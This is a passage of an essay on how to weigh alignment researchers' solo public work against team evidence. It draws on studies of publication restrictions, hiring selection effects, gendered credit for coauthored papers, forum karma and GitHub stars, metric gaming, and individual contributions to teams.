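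Imagine 200 researchers, of whom 100 are strong and 100 weak. Every strong researcher who is free to publish does so, and no weak one publishes anything good. If everyone is free, all the silent people are weak. If half are free, 50 strong researchers are silent along with the 100 weak ones, so a silent person has a one in three chance of being strong. If only a tenth are free, 90 strong researchers are silent, and the chance is 90/190, or 47%. In general, if f is the share who are free,

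probability that a silent person is strong = (1 − f) / (2 − f)

The table also shows the results of Dye's model with ability spread evenly from 0 to 100. In that version, people who are free to publish choose whether to publish, knowing how judges will interpret silence.

| Share free to publish | Chance that a silent person is strong | Average ability of silent people (0–100) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0% | 0 |
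| 90% | 9% | 24 |
| 50% | 33% | 41 |
| 10% | 47% | 49 |

When few people can publish, publishing nothing barely changes the judge's starting estimate, which was 50% in one case and 50 points in the other. But even if only 10% of people can't publish, those who publish nothing average 24 points, instead of the 0 they would average if everyone could.

The one in three figure applies only when the judge doesn't know whether the person was free to publish. The 150 silent people in that example include 50 strong and 50 weak researchers who couldn't publish, and 50 weak ones who could. If the judge learns that someone couldn't publish, the chance that they are strong rises back to 50%. If they could have published, it falls to zero. Asking about the person's contract can therefore help the judge more than estimating f carefully.

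In the example, strong and weak researchers are also equally likely to face restrictions, which is unlikely to be true if the most restrictive employers hire the best people. Suppose 70 of the 100 strong researchers and 30 of the weak ones work at labs that let nobody publish. Someone from those labs who has published nothing has a 70% chance of being strong. The judge should base that figure on what is known about the lab's hiring, because a lack of publications is not evidence about someone who couldn't have published.

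Real people may make the opposite mistake and judge silence too generously. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which one player could share information with another or withhold it. Players generally shared good news and withheld bad news, yet many recipients weren't sceptical enough about what was withheld unless they received repeated feedback. A judge who knows that a candidate had time, permission and a reason to publish should probably take an empty record more seriously than feels natural.

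### Who is free to publish

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Researchers found it harder to publish work that revealed commercially valuable techniques or exposed weaknesses in products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the field. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

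Publication rules may affect alignment researchers more than most of their colleagues, because much of their job is finding weaknesses in models. An embargo also hides recent work, so someone who joined a lab in the spring could have written an excellent paper by summer that no outsider will see before the new year.

Limits on what staff may say were still causing problems in November 2026. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration with legally binding restrictions among DeepMind employees in London. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* covers the same complaint. The evidence about other labs is less direct. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators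 could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. Companies this careful about outsiders' reports are probably also strict about what their own employees post.

Still, lab employees do publish. Nanda's long guide for newcomers came out in September 2025, several months after the reports of DeepMind's stricter review. Advice to beginners reveals few secrets, so it probably passed review easily. How freely a researcher can publish therefore depends on the kind of work. A confidentiality agreement may not stop staff from replicating an old public paper on a small open model at home, unless their contract also covers side projects. A judge can reasonably ask why someone has no such replication, but shouldn't expect a post about the lab's latest model.

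The easiest way to learn why someone has published little is to ask them what they were allowed to publish and how long approval took. They can usually answer without revealing the work itself. Their colleagues' publication records also help. If eight of the ten people on a team have posted something of their own in the past year, the other two were probably free to do so. If someone wrote a post every month until they joined a lab, the new job is a more likely explanation for their silence than a loss of ability.

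Vague claims need the same treatment. By Grossman's reasoning, a judge should take "contributed to an interpretability project" to mean a small contribution, because someone who led the project would have said so. That is fair to a student who could have given details, but it may be badly unfair to a lab employee whose lawyers approved only that phrase.

Many people who could publish don't want to. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck (2024), in *Career Concerns As Public Good*, found open-source activity about 12% higher among people searching for a job, but the surveys they review generally find that contributors care more about things like creativity and intellectual stimulation than about money or careers. The apples argument only works if sellers want a high price, and a researcher who would rather spend Saturdays climbing than impress a hiring manager is like a seller who doesn't care what the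 apples fetch. Another study in their review found that people with formal education were underrepresented among open-source developers, so contributors aren't a random sample of able programmers. Surveys of contributors also can't show how many good programmers never contribute.

Silence is weaker evidence once we allow for this, even when everyone has permission to publish. Suppose 60 of the 100 strong researchers publish good work, and 20 of the 100 weak ones publish something that passes for it. The silent group contains 40 strong and 80 weak researchers. A silent person has a one in three chance of being strong, the same as when half the strong researchers weren't allowed to publish. If half of each group also lacked permission, the chance would be 44%.

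### The false trade-off that hiring creates

A manager inside a lab may distrust solo work for a different reason. The manager notices that colleagues with impressive blogs did badly in their interviews, while those with no public work did very well. The lab's hiring rule could have produced this pattern even if public work and interview performance were unrelated among applicants.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the lab hires anyone who passes on solo work or on the interview. A fifth of applicants pass each, and passing one doesn't change a person's chance of passing the other.

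| | Passed the interview | Failed the interview |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passed on solo work | 40 hired | 160 hired |
| Failed on solo work | 160 hired | 640 rejected |

All 160 employees who didn't pass on solo work passed the interview, because that is how they got in. Of the 200 who passed on solo work, only 40 (20%) passed the interview. Among the 360 employees, the correlation between passing on solo work and passing the interview is −0.8. Among all 1,000 applicants it is zero, but the manager never meets the 640 who failed both. Statisticians call this selection effect Berkson's paradox.

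A less extreme hiring rule has much the same effect. Suppose the lab adds each applicant's solo-work score to their interview score and hires the top 10%. If the two scores are independent and normally distributed among applicants, their correlation among employees is about −0.7. Even if good solo researchers tend to interview well, with a correlation of +0.3 among applicants, the correlation among employees is about −0.5.

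The manager is right that a colleague with no public work probably had some other strength that got them hired, and an outsider can reasonably assume so too. But in this example, the next applicant with a good blog has the same 20% chance of passing the interview as anyone else, so it would be a mistake to expect them to do badly.

The same thing may explain why MATS's coding test barely predicted how well fellows did. Fellows with low test scores must have been admitted for other strengths, which could have hidden a real benefit from coding skill. The test may also just not have been useful. Data on admitted fellows alone can't show which explanation is right.

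A lab that keeps its application records can avoid the problem by including the people it rejected in the comparison. If it has records only for employees, it should compare people who got in by the same route. Of the 200 who passed the interview, 40 also passed on solo work. This 20% rate is the same as among all applicants, so the apparent trade-off disappears.

### What happens to team members when solo work doesn't count

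An employer who insists on solo work will miss able people who have little free time. But if the employer ignores solo work and judges everyone on what their teams produced, which might seem fairer, they have to decide who deserves credit for each joint paper.

In *Gender Differences in Recognition for Group Work* (2021), Sarsons, Gërxhani and colleagues studied how economics departments make that decision. They collected the CVs of 613 economists, 137 of them women, who came up for tenure (a permanent university post) at 35 leading US departments between 1985 and 2014. About 73% of the men and 52% of the women received tenure, although both groups had published about eight papers on average. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of paper added to a person's chances, allowing for journal quality, citations, field and department.

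| Each additional paper | Men, percentage points | Women, percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Written alone | 9.5 | 15.5 |
| Written with others | 7.4 | 4.7 |
| Written only with men | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| Written only with women | 8.4 | 10.4 |

Women who wrote all their papers alone got tenure about as often as comparable men. Among people who always wrote with others, 72% of men got tenure, but only about 37% of women did. Sarsons and colleagues estimate that treating men's and women's papers alike would close about 39% of the overall gap in tenure rates. The figure of 10.4 is imprecise because it comes from few papers, but the difference between working with men and working with women is hard to explain if departments were only rewarding good papers.

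Men also gained nearly as much from a joint paper as from a solo one, so two male coauthors could each get most of the credit for the same paper. A judge who admires each member of a lab team in turn for the same result makes the same mistake.

The penalty might not reflect bias if weaker women tended to team up with stronger men, or if women did less of the work. Sarsons and colleagues found no sign that abler women avoided joint papers, and their results held when they allowed for co-authors' seniority. In a survey, women expected about as much credit as men did for a joint paper in a top journal, so they don't seem to have anticipated the penalty. Because a CV can't show who did the work, the researchers turned to experiments in which they knew.

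In one experiment, online workers took short quizzes on their own. Another 506 people then saw either two workers' separate scores or only the combined score of a man and a woman, and predicted how each worker would do on a second quiz. When they saw separate maths scores, their predictions for men and women did not differ significantly. When they saw a combined maths score, they expected the woman to do 0.24 points worse out of 5. For grammar, their predictions did not differ significantly in either case, but they favoured the women after the researchers showed them that women scored higher on average.

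Men scored higher in maths on average, 2.72 against 2.51 for women, so the predicted gap of 0.24 was about right for the group. This makes the result less damning. The predictors used an average to fill in what they couldn't see, which can be accurate overall but still give too little credit to a woman who had earned most of a pair's points.

The other experiment used tasks at which men and women usually do about equally well. Sarsons and colleagues asked 479 recruiters to choose among candidates and paid them according to how well the chosen candidate had done. Gender made no difference when recruiters saw individual scores. When they saw only pairs' combined scores, gender still had no effect on average, but male and female recruiters chose differently. For a word-finding task, male recruiters' odds of picking a given woman were 25% lower than for a comparable man, while female recruiters'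 odds were 39% higher. Recruiters mostly followed their beliefs about which gender was better at the task.

Alignment may be less prone to this than economics, where authors are usually listed alphabetically, which hides who led the work. According to Inside Higher Ed, Sarsons found no such gender effect among sociologists, who put the lead author first, though the sample was small. But author order reveals little about what the people in the middle of a lab paper's long list contributed. Stereotypes can do the most damage to how these people are judged, and a good solo piece can do the most to correct it.

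A policy of ignoring solo work could therefore hurt some of the people it is meant to help. A mother who gets too little credit for joint papers and has no free evenings would lose whether or not solo work counted. It is fairer to count solo work in an applicant's favour without requiring it, and to ask team leaders about each person's part in joint work before guessing at it.

An employer can also reduce the effect of unequal spare time by paying candidates to do a project. Paying ten shortlisted candidates $50 an hour for a 20-hour project costs $10,000 and gives the judge one piece of work from each. Candidates with jobs or children may need a month to fit it in. Some people will secretly work for 30 hours, but that is a much smaller advantage than having 1,000 free hours a year when someone else has 200.

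## Telling popular work from good work

Few judges can pay every candidate for a trial project. It is much easier to check the votes, stars, followers and citations beside a person's existing work, but these all measure visibility. Good work tends to get noticed, but so does work by people who are already famous and work that was lucky in its first few hours.

Upvotes, stars, followers and citations reflect different actions. Readers may upvote a post because they learned something, because they agree with it or because they like the author. GitHub users star a project to show appreciation, or just to bookmark it, and may never open it again. Followers subscribe to a person, so someone with one famous project in 2021 may still have most of the followers it brought. A citation takes more effort, since somebody has to write a paper, but it may be a criticism. For example, nostalgebraist's logit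 lens has citations from work that found it unreliable on some models.

These numbers are also totals, so they depend on the size of the audience. Suppose 60 people can follow a technical post and half upvote it, while 1,000 people read a post about office politics at AI labs and a tenth upvote it. The technical post gets 30 votes and the office politics post gets 100, although readers of the technical post were five times as likely to upvote it.

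### Forty-eight songs in eight worlds

To see how much of a work's popularity is luck, a researcher would have to run history several times. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to play, rate and download. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned each of the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

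The choices of participants who saw no counts served as a measure of quality, but only in the sense of what these listeners liked when nobody influenced them. Success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in that group, and which songs became hits varied from world to world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each person. The second time, people in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which is more like a forum's front page. Success became both more unequal and harder to predict in the second version.

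Salganik and Watts (2009) later got similar results from a very different pool of participants. Another follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, inverted the download counts shown to some of its 12,207 participants, so that unpopular songs looked like hits. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although the very best songs tended to regain their popularity.

Quality probably counts for more on a research forum than in a music market, because a reader can find a bug in an experiment, while nobody can prove a listener wrong about a song. However, Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets than in their experiment, because real markets have critics and advertising. In the experiment, the middling songs had the least predictable ranks, and most candidates who need a close look are also somewhere in the middle. A judge choosing between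 two candidates whose posts got 60 and 90 votes should treat the votes as close to a tie.

In *LW anchoring experiment*, Gwern looked for the same effect on LessWrong in 2012. After publishing a post, Gwern or another volunteer flipped a coin to decide whether to comment from a second account that they had upvoted it or downvoted it, giving a generic reason. Posts with the positive comment averaged 44 points a month later, compared with 21 for those with the negative one. But there were only 17 posts, and one was very popular. Without it the positive group averaged 33, and the remaining difference could easily be chance (p = 0.20). *Social Influence Bias*, a much larger randomised experiment on a news site that Gwern also quotes, gives better evidence. Artificially positive early ratings there raised final ratings by 25% on average, while users corrected artificially negative ones.

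### Votes on LessWrong and the review a year later

LessWrong members earn points, called karma, when people upvote what they write, and members with more karma have stronger votes. According to a guide by jimrandomh and others, an ordinary vote is worth one point from a new member and two from someone with 1,000 karma. Members can also cast a strong vote, which is worth one point from a new member, 6 at 1,000 karma, 9 at 10,000 and a maximum of 16 at 500,000. A strong vote from someone with 25,000 karma is worth 10 points, so five such members can give a post as many points as 50 newcomers can.

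Weighting votes by karma makes it harder for a crowd of new accounts to push up a bad post, and people with a lot of karma usually know the subjects the site covers. But they earned that karma by writing often and being popular. A post's score therefore depends partly on earlier popularity, because well-known authors attract more readers and members whose own posts were popular have the most voting power.

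For alignment work, an author's Alignment Forum karma is a slightly better measure than their combined LessWrong score, because it leaves out whatever they earned with essays on other subjects. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ* explains that everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, but that the two sites keep separate karma. An author's LessWrong profile can show both scores.

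LessWrong members also vote again on each year's posts, once they have had time to see which ones lasted. They nominate posts and debate them for four weeks, and every post with at least one written review goes on to a two-week final vote, according to LessWrong. The final vote is quadratic, so each extra vote for the same post uses up more of a voter's budget than the one before. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reports that members wrote 4,826 posts and nominated 671 of them, 94 people wrote reviews, 363 voted, and 50 posts made the final list. Joe Carlsmith wrote six of those 50.

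Karma predicted votes in the first of these reviews only moderately well. Among the finalists from 2018, the correlation between karma and votes was about 0.36, or 0.43 without one post that voters had marked down heavily, apparently because of who wrote it. Karma therefore accounted for 13% to 18% of the variation in votes.

That comparison may understate how informative karma is, because posts with little karma seldom reach the final vote and so drop out. It may also overstate this, because the review is more considered than karma but not independent of it. People vote for posts they have read, and they have read more of the popular ones. In the recent reviews, LessWrong has also multiplied each review vote by the voter's strong-vote power, so the same members dominate both counts.

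A high score doesn't reliably identify good work either. When a post reaches 100 karma, a bot opens a betting market on whether it will make the top 50. *The LessWrong Team Was Selling Dollars For 86 Cents* explains that each market starts at a 14% chance, and its title suggests that this was too high, since a bet against the post cost 86 cents and usually paid a dollar. Even at 14%, six out of seven such posts would miss the list. But only about 1% of all posts from 2024 made it, so a post with 100 karma still has a much better chance than the average post.

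### What developers publish when they want a job

People also change what they publish when they want someone to notice them. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck measured the 12% increase in open-source activity among job seekers by counting commits, or saved changes to code, in projects with only one contributor.

Their data cover 22,896 GitHub developers who moved to another city between 2015 and 2021. About a third, 7,211 people, changed employer at the same time. The rest served as the comparison group, because moving disrupts people's free time with or without a new job. The two groups' activity followed parallel paths until about 15 months before the move. Over those 15 months, the job changers did about 12% more than the comparison group. The gap reached 24.5% between 14 and 10 months before the move, when many were probably preparing applications, and then shrank to between 6% and 10%. After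 the move, the job changers did about 8% less than before their job search, again relative to the comparison group.

The extra work was in areas that employers were likely to value. Web development and data engineering grew most, and the increase was nearly twice as large in the best-paid programming languages as in lower-paid ones. Most of the extra commits were in projects that nobody had starred or copied. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck caution that many of these projects were probably websites displaying the person's existing work, which visitors can use without starring the code. Developers who moved to universities showed an increase of about 18%, while those who moved to the biggest technology companies showed no significant increase, perhaps because they already had strong credentials.

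A 12% increase means about nine tenths of the solo work from the job-search period would have appeared anyway, so a judge has no reason to dismiss a portfolio because its author wanted a job. The true effect may be larger, because some people in the comparison group probably changed jobs without updating their profiles, and the researchers could date moves only to within about six months. The data also end before AI coding agents made extra activity so easy to produce.

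The study is most worrying for employers who judge candidates by the amount of activity on a profile, as some employers interviewed about GitHub did. A run of commits to a personal website will impress them, even though the code is of no use to anyone else.

### Bought stars and profile badges

An employer who looked at stars instead of activity would ignore most of that extra work, but people can buy stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched for bought stars in records of all public activity on GitHub from July 2019 to December 2024. It looked for accounts that starred one project and then went quiet, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within the same 30 days.

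A study of GitHub stars found about six million suspected fakes, and 18,617 repositories that had probably run a campaign to get them. The study can't prove that any particular star is fake, but GitHub or the owners had deleted 90% of those repositories, compared with 5% of a random sample. Suspected fake stars made up at most about 1% of all stars in any month, but they were much more common among projects that were suddenly popular. In July 2024, about one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a suspected campaign.

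Most of the fake-star campaigns promoted malware, often disguised as pirated software or game cheats. In a sample of the repositories still online, though, AI projects were the largest legitimate group, at about 17%, and many of them held code for academic papers. Earlier reports cited by He and colleagues describe developers who faked their profiles to compete for jobs. Anyone judging a researcher should still be slow to accuse them of buying stars, because sellers' accounts also star innocent projects to look normal.

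Fake stars bought for a project attract some real ones, but not for long. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, compared with 0.36% for the same increase in real stars. From the third month the relationship turned slightly negative, perhaps because visitors found little other activity in the project. Employers could still be misled, since a job application needs to look good for only a few weeks.

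GitHub's profile badges are harder to buy but not much more useful. In *A Lot of Talk and a Badge*, Calefato, Quaranta and Lanubile (2023) followed about 6,000 developers through 2022, the year GitHub introduced most of these badges. The Pull Shark badge, given for getting contributions accepted, barely predicted how many commits a developer made. A randomly chosen developer with the badge would have made more commits than one without it only about 51% of the time. Another badge, YOLO, is given for adding code to a project without any review.

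The exception was Starstruck, which GitHub gives to people who have created a repository with at least 16 stars. Its holders had more followers than other developers in about 85% of such comparisons, so the badge is a good sign of popularity. Calefato and colleagues estimate that introducing the badge also raised holders' follower counts by 18.4%. Holders already had about four times as many followers as other developers, so some of that growth may have had other causes. If the estimate is right, the badge brought people more followers without any change in their code.

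### Why a measure gets worse as more people rely on it

In *Muddled Information* (2019), Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik use a model to show that as more jobs and money depend on a measure like this, it reveals more about skill at gaming and less about the trait the judge wants to know. People in the model differ both in that trait, which is what they would do if nobody were watching, and in how easily they can raise the measure when they have an incentive to. As the stakes rise, the people who are good at gaming raise their scores the most.

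A simple version has one equation:

score = skill + s × gaming

Here s represents how much is at stake, and skill and gaming are independent and vary equally between people. The share of the variance in scores that is due to skill is then 1/(1 + s²). If both are normally distributed, it is also easy to work out what to expect of someone whose score is two standard deviations above average:

| Stakes (s) | Share of variance due to skill | Expected skill, in standard deviations above average | Expected gaming, in standard deviations above average |
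|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 80% | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.9 | 1.8 |

When little depends on forum scores, the top scorers are mostly very good researchers, but when a lot depends on them, the top scorers are mostly people who know which topics the forum likes and have friends who vote early. This can happen even if the same people are writing posts and their research is just as good as before.

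Gaming does this damage only because people differ in how much they do it. If everyone added the same ten points to their score, the ranking wouldn't change. Frankel and Kartik also point out that showing a measure to more observers can make it less informative for those already using it. A fund that quietly checks karma may learn something from it, but if five labs announce that they do the same, the fund will learn less.

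The assumption that skill and gaming are unrelated may be too pessimistic. If the gaming term mostly reflects a talent for clear writing, and that talent has a correlation of 0.5 with research skill, then at s = 2 scores would account for 57% of the differences in skill, up from 20%. So how well votes measure researchers depends partly on whether good researchers also tend to be good at getting attention, which nobody seems to have measured in alignment.

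### Research that aims to be recognised

Popular work is especially hard to tell from good work in alignment because feedback on ideas comes slowly. In the meantime, research counts as good if respected researchers think so, and people become respected by doing research that counts as good. A newcomer who notices this may start choosing problems by what senior researchers will like rather than by what matters. Weighted votes create the same loop on the website. This can happen without cynicism, since people enjoy working on what their friends admire.

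People can also trust someone's judgment in one area because of their skill in another, which psychologists call a halo effect. In *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes*, Nanda (2025) says this happens to him. When he gives talks on interpretability, people ask whether the field will help with alignment, or whether any of it matters if some labs ignore safety. He thinks they take his answers far too seriously because of his research.

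His reason is that the two skills develop under different conditions. Interpretability researchers soon learn from experiments when an idea is wrong, but someone with a mistaken view of how governments will respond to advanced AI may hold it for years without finding out. Some people do well only when they get quick feedback. Strategic questions also require knowledge of economics and politics, and nobody selects interpretability researchers for that. Nanda counts ground-breaking research as better evidence of judgement, especially if someone has done it more than once. Even then, he says, it shows that they can pursue an ambitious goal, but not necessarily that they can tell which goals will matter.

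A judge should therefore ask what kind of work earned the researcher's reputation. A programme seeking a research mentor can give substantial weight to a series of admired experiments. A government office seeking advice on AI policy should look for the person's past predictions or policy work and give the experiments much less weight.

Popularity can still be a sign of good work, because explaining research well is part of doing it. A result that nobody else can understand is of little use to the field. *How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025) lists "distill" as the last of three stages of research, after exploring and understanding. If a post is popular because it made a difficult idea clear to 500 people, it is valuable work, and a lab may want more of it.

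Popular work also gets more scrutiny. Suppose each expert reader has a 2% chance of noticing a serious error in a post and pointing it out. The chance that at least one of them does so is 18% with 10 such readers and 98% with 200. The absence of serious objections is therefore better evidence that a post is sound if the post is widely read than if it is obscure and may have had no critics. The commenters who corrected part of nostalgebraist's account of GPT-2 might never have seen it if it had appeared on a personal website with a dozen visitors.

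The 2% figure is invented, and the real one may be lower for famous authors if people are reluctant to contradict them. The argument is also a much stronger reason to read the comments than to count the votes. A judge who wants to know whether a researcher explains things clearly can tell from two pages of their writing, without knowing how many people upvoted it.

### Judging the work before its reception

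The easiest safeguard is for the judge to read the work and write down a rating, with the main reason for it, before checking the votes or stars. If the work is far more popular than the rating suggests, the judge may have missed something and should look for it in the comments. They should change the rating only if they find a reason, because otherwise it would just reflect the work's popularity. Someone who can't follow the research at all would do better to ask an expert to go through the same steps than to rely on the counts.

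To reduce halo effects, a colleague can give the judge the text in a blank document, without the author's name, votes or comments. Comparing two anonymous pieces on the same problem is easier still, because the judge has to say which has better evidence and can't just decide that both seem impressive. This won't work for a post that everyone in the field recognises, so the colleague should pick something less well known. The judge will eventually need the name to check who helped and how much time the author had, but can give a first rating without it.

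Choosing a piece at random helps offset differences in spare time. It also helps reduce the influence of fame, because the judge has already heard praise for the author's best-known post. A colleague can list everything the person published in the past two years and roll a die to pick one. If the random piece is much weaker than the famous one, reading a third will help show which is more typical.

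Finally, the judge can ask who used the work. For software, this is partly public, since package registries list which other packages depend on a given one. He et al. found 738 packages linked to repositories with suspected star campaigns, and about 70% had no other package depending on them, however many stars they had. A new research tool may have few dependents even if people use it, because researchers often use libraries in notebooks they never publish. In that case, the tool's author can name two or three users.

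For a post or small paper, the equivalent is someone who repeated the experiment, built on it or dropped a plan because of it. You can learn more from a short call with that person than from a count, because they can describe what they tried and where the work fell short. Fame also affects use, since people try a well-known researcher's tool before a stranger's, so it helps to ask whether users still had a use for it six months later.

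## How much weight solo work deserves beside team evidence

A judge might read three excellent posts by one researcher, check who helped with them and call somebody who used the results. The judge must still decide how much the posts should raise their estimate of what the researcher would add to a team, especially if another candidate has no posts but strong support from former colleagues.

The weight solo work deserves depends on its reliability and carry-over. Reliability is the share of the variation in solo scores that reflects lasting differences between people rather than luck. Carry-over is the correlation between how well people work alone and how much they add to a team. Nobody seems to have measured either in alignment research, so a judge has to rely on studies of economists, laboratory volunteers and heart surgeons.

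### How far a few good pieces should move the estimate

The economists' figures in *Teams* give one solo piece a reliability of about 1/3, and averaging several pieces raises it. If one piece has reliability r, then k pieces have

reliability = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

With r at 1/3, this simplifies to k/(k + 2). The judge can then estimate the person's ability:

estimate = average for comparable people + reliability × (person's mean score − average for comparable people)

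Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls every estimate towards the average, most strongly when there is little evidence. The table applies it to someone whose pieces average 80 when comparable people average 50.

| Solo pieces | Reliability | Estimated ability |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.33 | 60 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 68 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 71 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 75 |

The first piece raises the estimate by 10 points, while the sixth through tenth together add less than 4. A judge with time to read 30 pieces will usually do better reading three pieces by each of ten candidates than ten pieces by each of three.

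Shrinkage can also change a ranking. Someone with a single piece that scored 90 gets an estimate of 63, while someone whose ten pieces averaged 75 gets 71. Most readers would probably be more impressed by the 90.

A busy researcher with two pieces scored at 80 gets an estimate of only 65, ten points less than someone with ten pieces of the same quality. The formula raises the estimate for anyone whose two pieces were poor, but it puts good researchers with little time at a disadvantage. Ignoring luck would lead the judge to overrate everyone who had one fluke, so it is better to get more evidence about the busy candidate, for example from a paid project or a former colleague.

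The estimate also depends on the comparison group. Suppose three pieces score 80 on average. If their author is a newcomer and newcomers average 50, the estimate is 68. If the author works at a lab whose staff average 65, it is 74. The extra 6 points are fair if the lab's staff are that much better, but otherwise the researcher gets them only for the lab's reputation. A judge who isn't sure should use one average for everybody.

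Judges also misread work. If a judge's errors add half as much noise as luck does, the reliability of three pieces falls from 0.60 to 0.50. Adding a second, independent judge raises it to about 0.55.

### An experiment with shuffled teams

To measure how well solo performance carries over to teams, a researcher needs to see the same people work alone and in several teams, without letting them choose their teammates. Weidmann and Deming (2021) did this in *Team Players* with volunteers from a Harvard laboratory's participant pool.

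The volunteers first took tests alone and online. In one, they had 15 guesses to find the highest point of an unknown mathematical function. Another tested their memory for words, images and stories, and a third used visual puzzles like those in intelligence tests. About 11 days later they came to a lab and did versions of the same tasks in teams of three. Each person drew balls from a bag to determine their teams, and worked in up to four teams over two visits. The main analysis covers 255 people and 343 teams.

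Weidmann and Deming predicted each team's results from its members' solo scores, then checked whether teams tended to beat the prediction when a particular person was on them. A single good result could have many causes, but if someone's teams keep beating the prediction with randomly chosen teammates, that person is probably one of the causes. The researchers call such people team players. A chess grandmaster would improve a chess team without necessarily being a team player in this sense, because the grandmaster's own skill already explains the improvement.

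Some people were team players, meaning they raised a team's score more than solo skill predicted. Someone one standard deviation above average in this respect raised the score by about 0.13 standard deviations beyond that prediction, about 65% of the effect of an equally large difference in skill at the task. Random shuffling would produce a result this strong less than 3% of the time.

Intelligence, personality, age, gender and education did not predict who the team players were, and a test of recognising emotions from photographs of people's eyes predicted it only weakly (a correlation of 0.16). Part of the team players' effect may come from effort, since teams with a strong team player rushed the puzzles 5% of the time, compared with 13% for other teams. People also remembered more when their teammates were good at reading emotions, even though each person had memorised different material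 and the others couldn't help with the answers. A blog post can't show whether a researcher has these effects on teammates.

The results also give a rough figure for carry-over. When Weidmann and Deming ignored solo skill, people's effects on their teams had a standard deviation of 0.244. Allowing for skill cut this to 0.129. Squaring both figures to get variances shows that skill explains 72% of the variance, which implies a carry-over of about 0.85. Weidmann and Deming put skill's share of the variance at about half, which would imply a carry-over of about 0.7, but half is roughly the fall in the standard deviation, not the variance. Even 0.85 may be too low for these tasks, because every team had one member from the top, middle and bottom third of the solo tests, which evened out skill between teams and hid some of its effect.

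Solo performance probably carries over to teamwork less in research than it did for the volunteers, who did nearly the same short, objectively scored tasks alone and together. A researcher who moves from writing posts at home to working in a lab must work with a shared codebase, other people's deadlines and a question somebody else chose.

The experiment also gives reason not to read too much into anyone's team record. Even after four randomly assigned teams, the estimate for each individual was noisy, so Weidmann and Deming focused on how much people differed overall. When they tested the estimates on a new code-breaking task, teams with better team players did better on average, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.185). Few alignment researchers have worked on four comparable teams, and their managers didn't assign them at random.

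### Surgeons who work at two hospitals

An employer may prefer a strong record at another lab to any amount of solo work, but some of that record may depend on the lab. Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, looked for such dependence among heart surgeons in Pennsylvania. About 30% of the surgeons operated at more than one hospital in a typical three-month period, with different nurses, technicians and equipment at each.

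Huckman and Pisano studied more than 38,000 bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in 1994 and 1995. They compared how many patients died in hospital, adjusting for how ill the patients had been. Surgeons who had recently operated more at a hospital lost a smaller share of their patients there. About 18 more operations at that hospital in the previous quarter were associated with a 0.34 percentage point drop in the risk of death, which was typically 1.8%. More operations at other hospitals made almost no difference.

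One surgeon had an adjusted death rate of 0.7% at the hospital where he did 143 operations and 3.6% at the one where he did 74. The researchers picked this example for its contrast, and the unadjusted figures are only about one death at the first hospital and five at the second, so luck may explain much of the gap. The evidence from all the surgeons is much stronger.

Surgeons may do better at a familiar hospital because they know its staff and routines, or because the hospital gives its best nurses to the surgeons who bring in the most patients. In the published version of *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, Huckman and Pisano (2006) controlled for each surgeon's share of the hospital's operations. Practice at the hospital still helped, but the difference between its effect and that of practice elsewhere was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13). They lean towards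 familiarity as the explanation but call this evidence preliminary.

Later research supports the value of familiarity between colleagues. Chen (2021), in *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, studied two heart procedures and measured how often the doctor performing the procedure had worked with the doctors who cared for the patient in hospital. When this shared experience was one standard deviation greater, 10% to 14% fewer patients died within 30 days.

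These studies are about practice more than talent, so a surgeon's skill may carry over between hospitals even if the benefit of last month's operations doesn't. In most of Huckman and Pisano's calculations, surgeons with worse results across all their hospitals in one quarter also did worse in the next, but this link disappeared in calculations that allowed for fixed differences between hospitals.

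The evidence on surgeons is a reason to discount alignment researchers' team records as well as their solo ones. A researcher who did superbly at one lab knew its tools and people, and won't have either at a new employer. Huckman and Pisano warn managers to be more critical of the "best-athlete" approach to hiring, in which firms recruit stars and expect them to perform anywhere. Good posts written at home with public tools at least don't depend on the old lab. A lab record therefore needs its own estimate of how much will carry over, which should be highest when the new team resembles the old one or when a lab is promoting its own employee.

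### Three solo pieces or two good references

Take an invented researcher, P, whose three solo pieces average 2 standard deviations above the norm. That is better than about 98% of comparable researchers would average over three pieces. With each quantity measured in its own standard deviations, the calculation uses the square root of the reliability:

expected team contribution = carry-over × √reliability × solo score

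The square root is needed because luck makes averages of three pieces vary more than ability does. If ability has a standard deviation of 1, the averages have a standard deviation of 1.29. P's average is two of these larger standard deviations above the norm, or 2.58, and 60% of that is 1.55, the same as √0.60 × 2.

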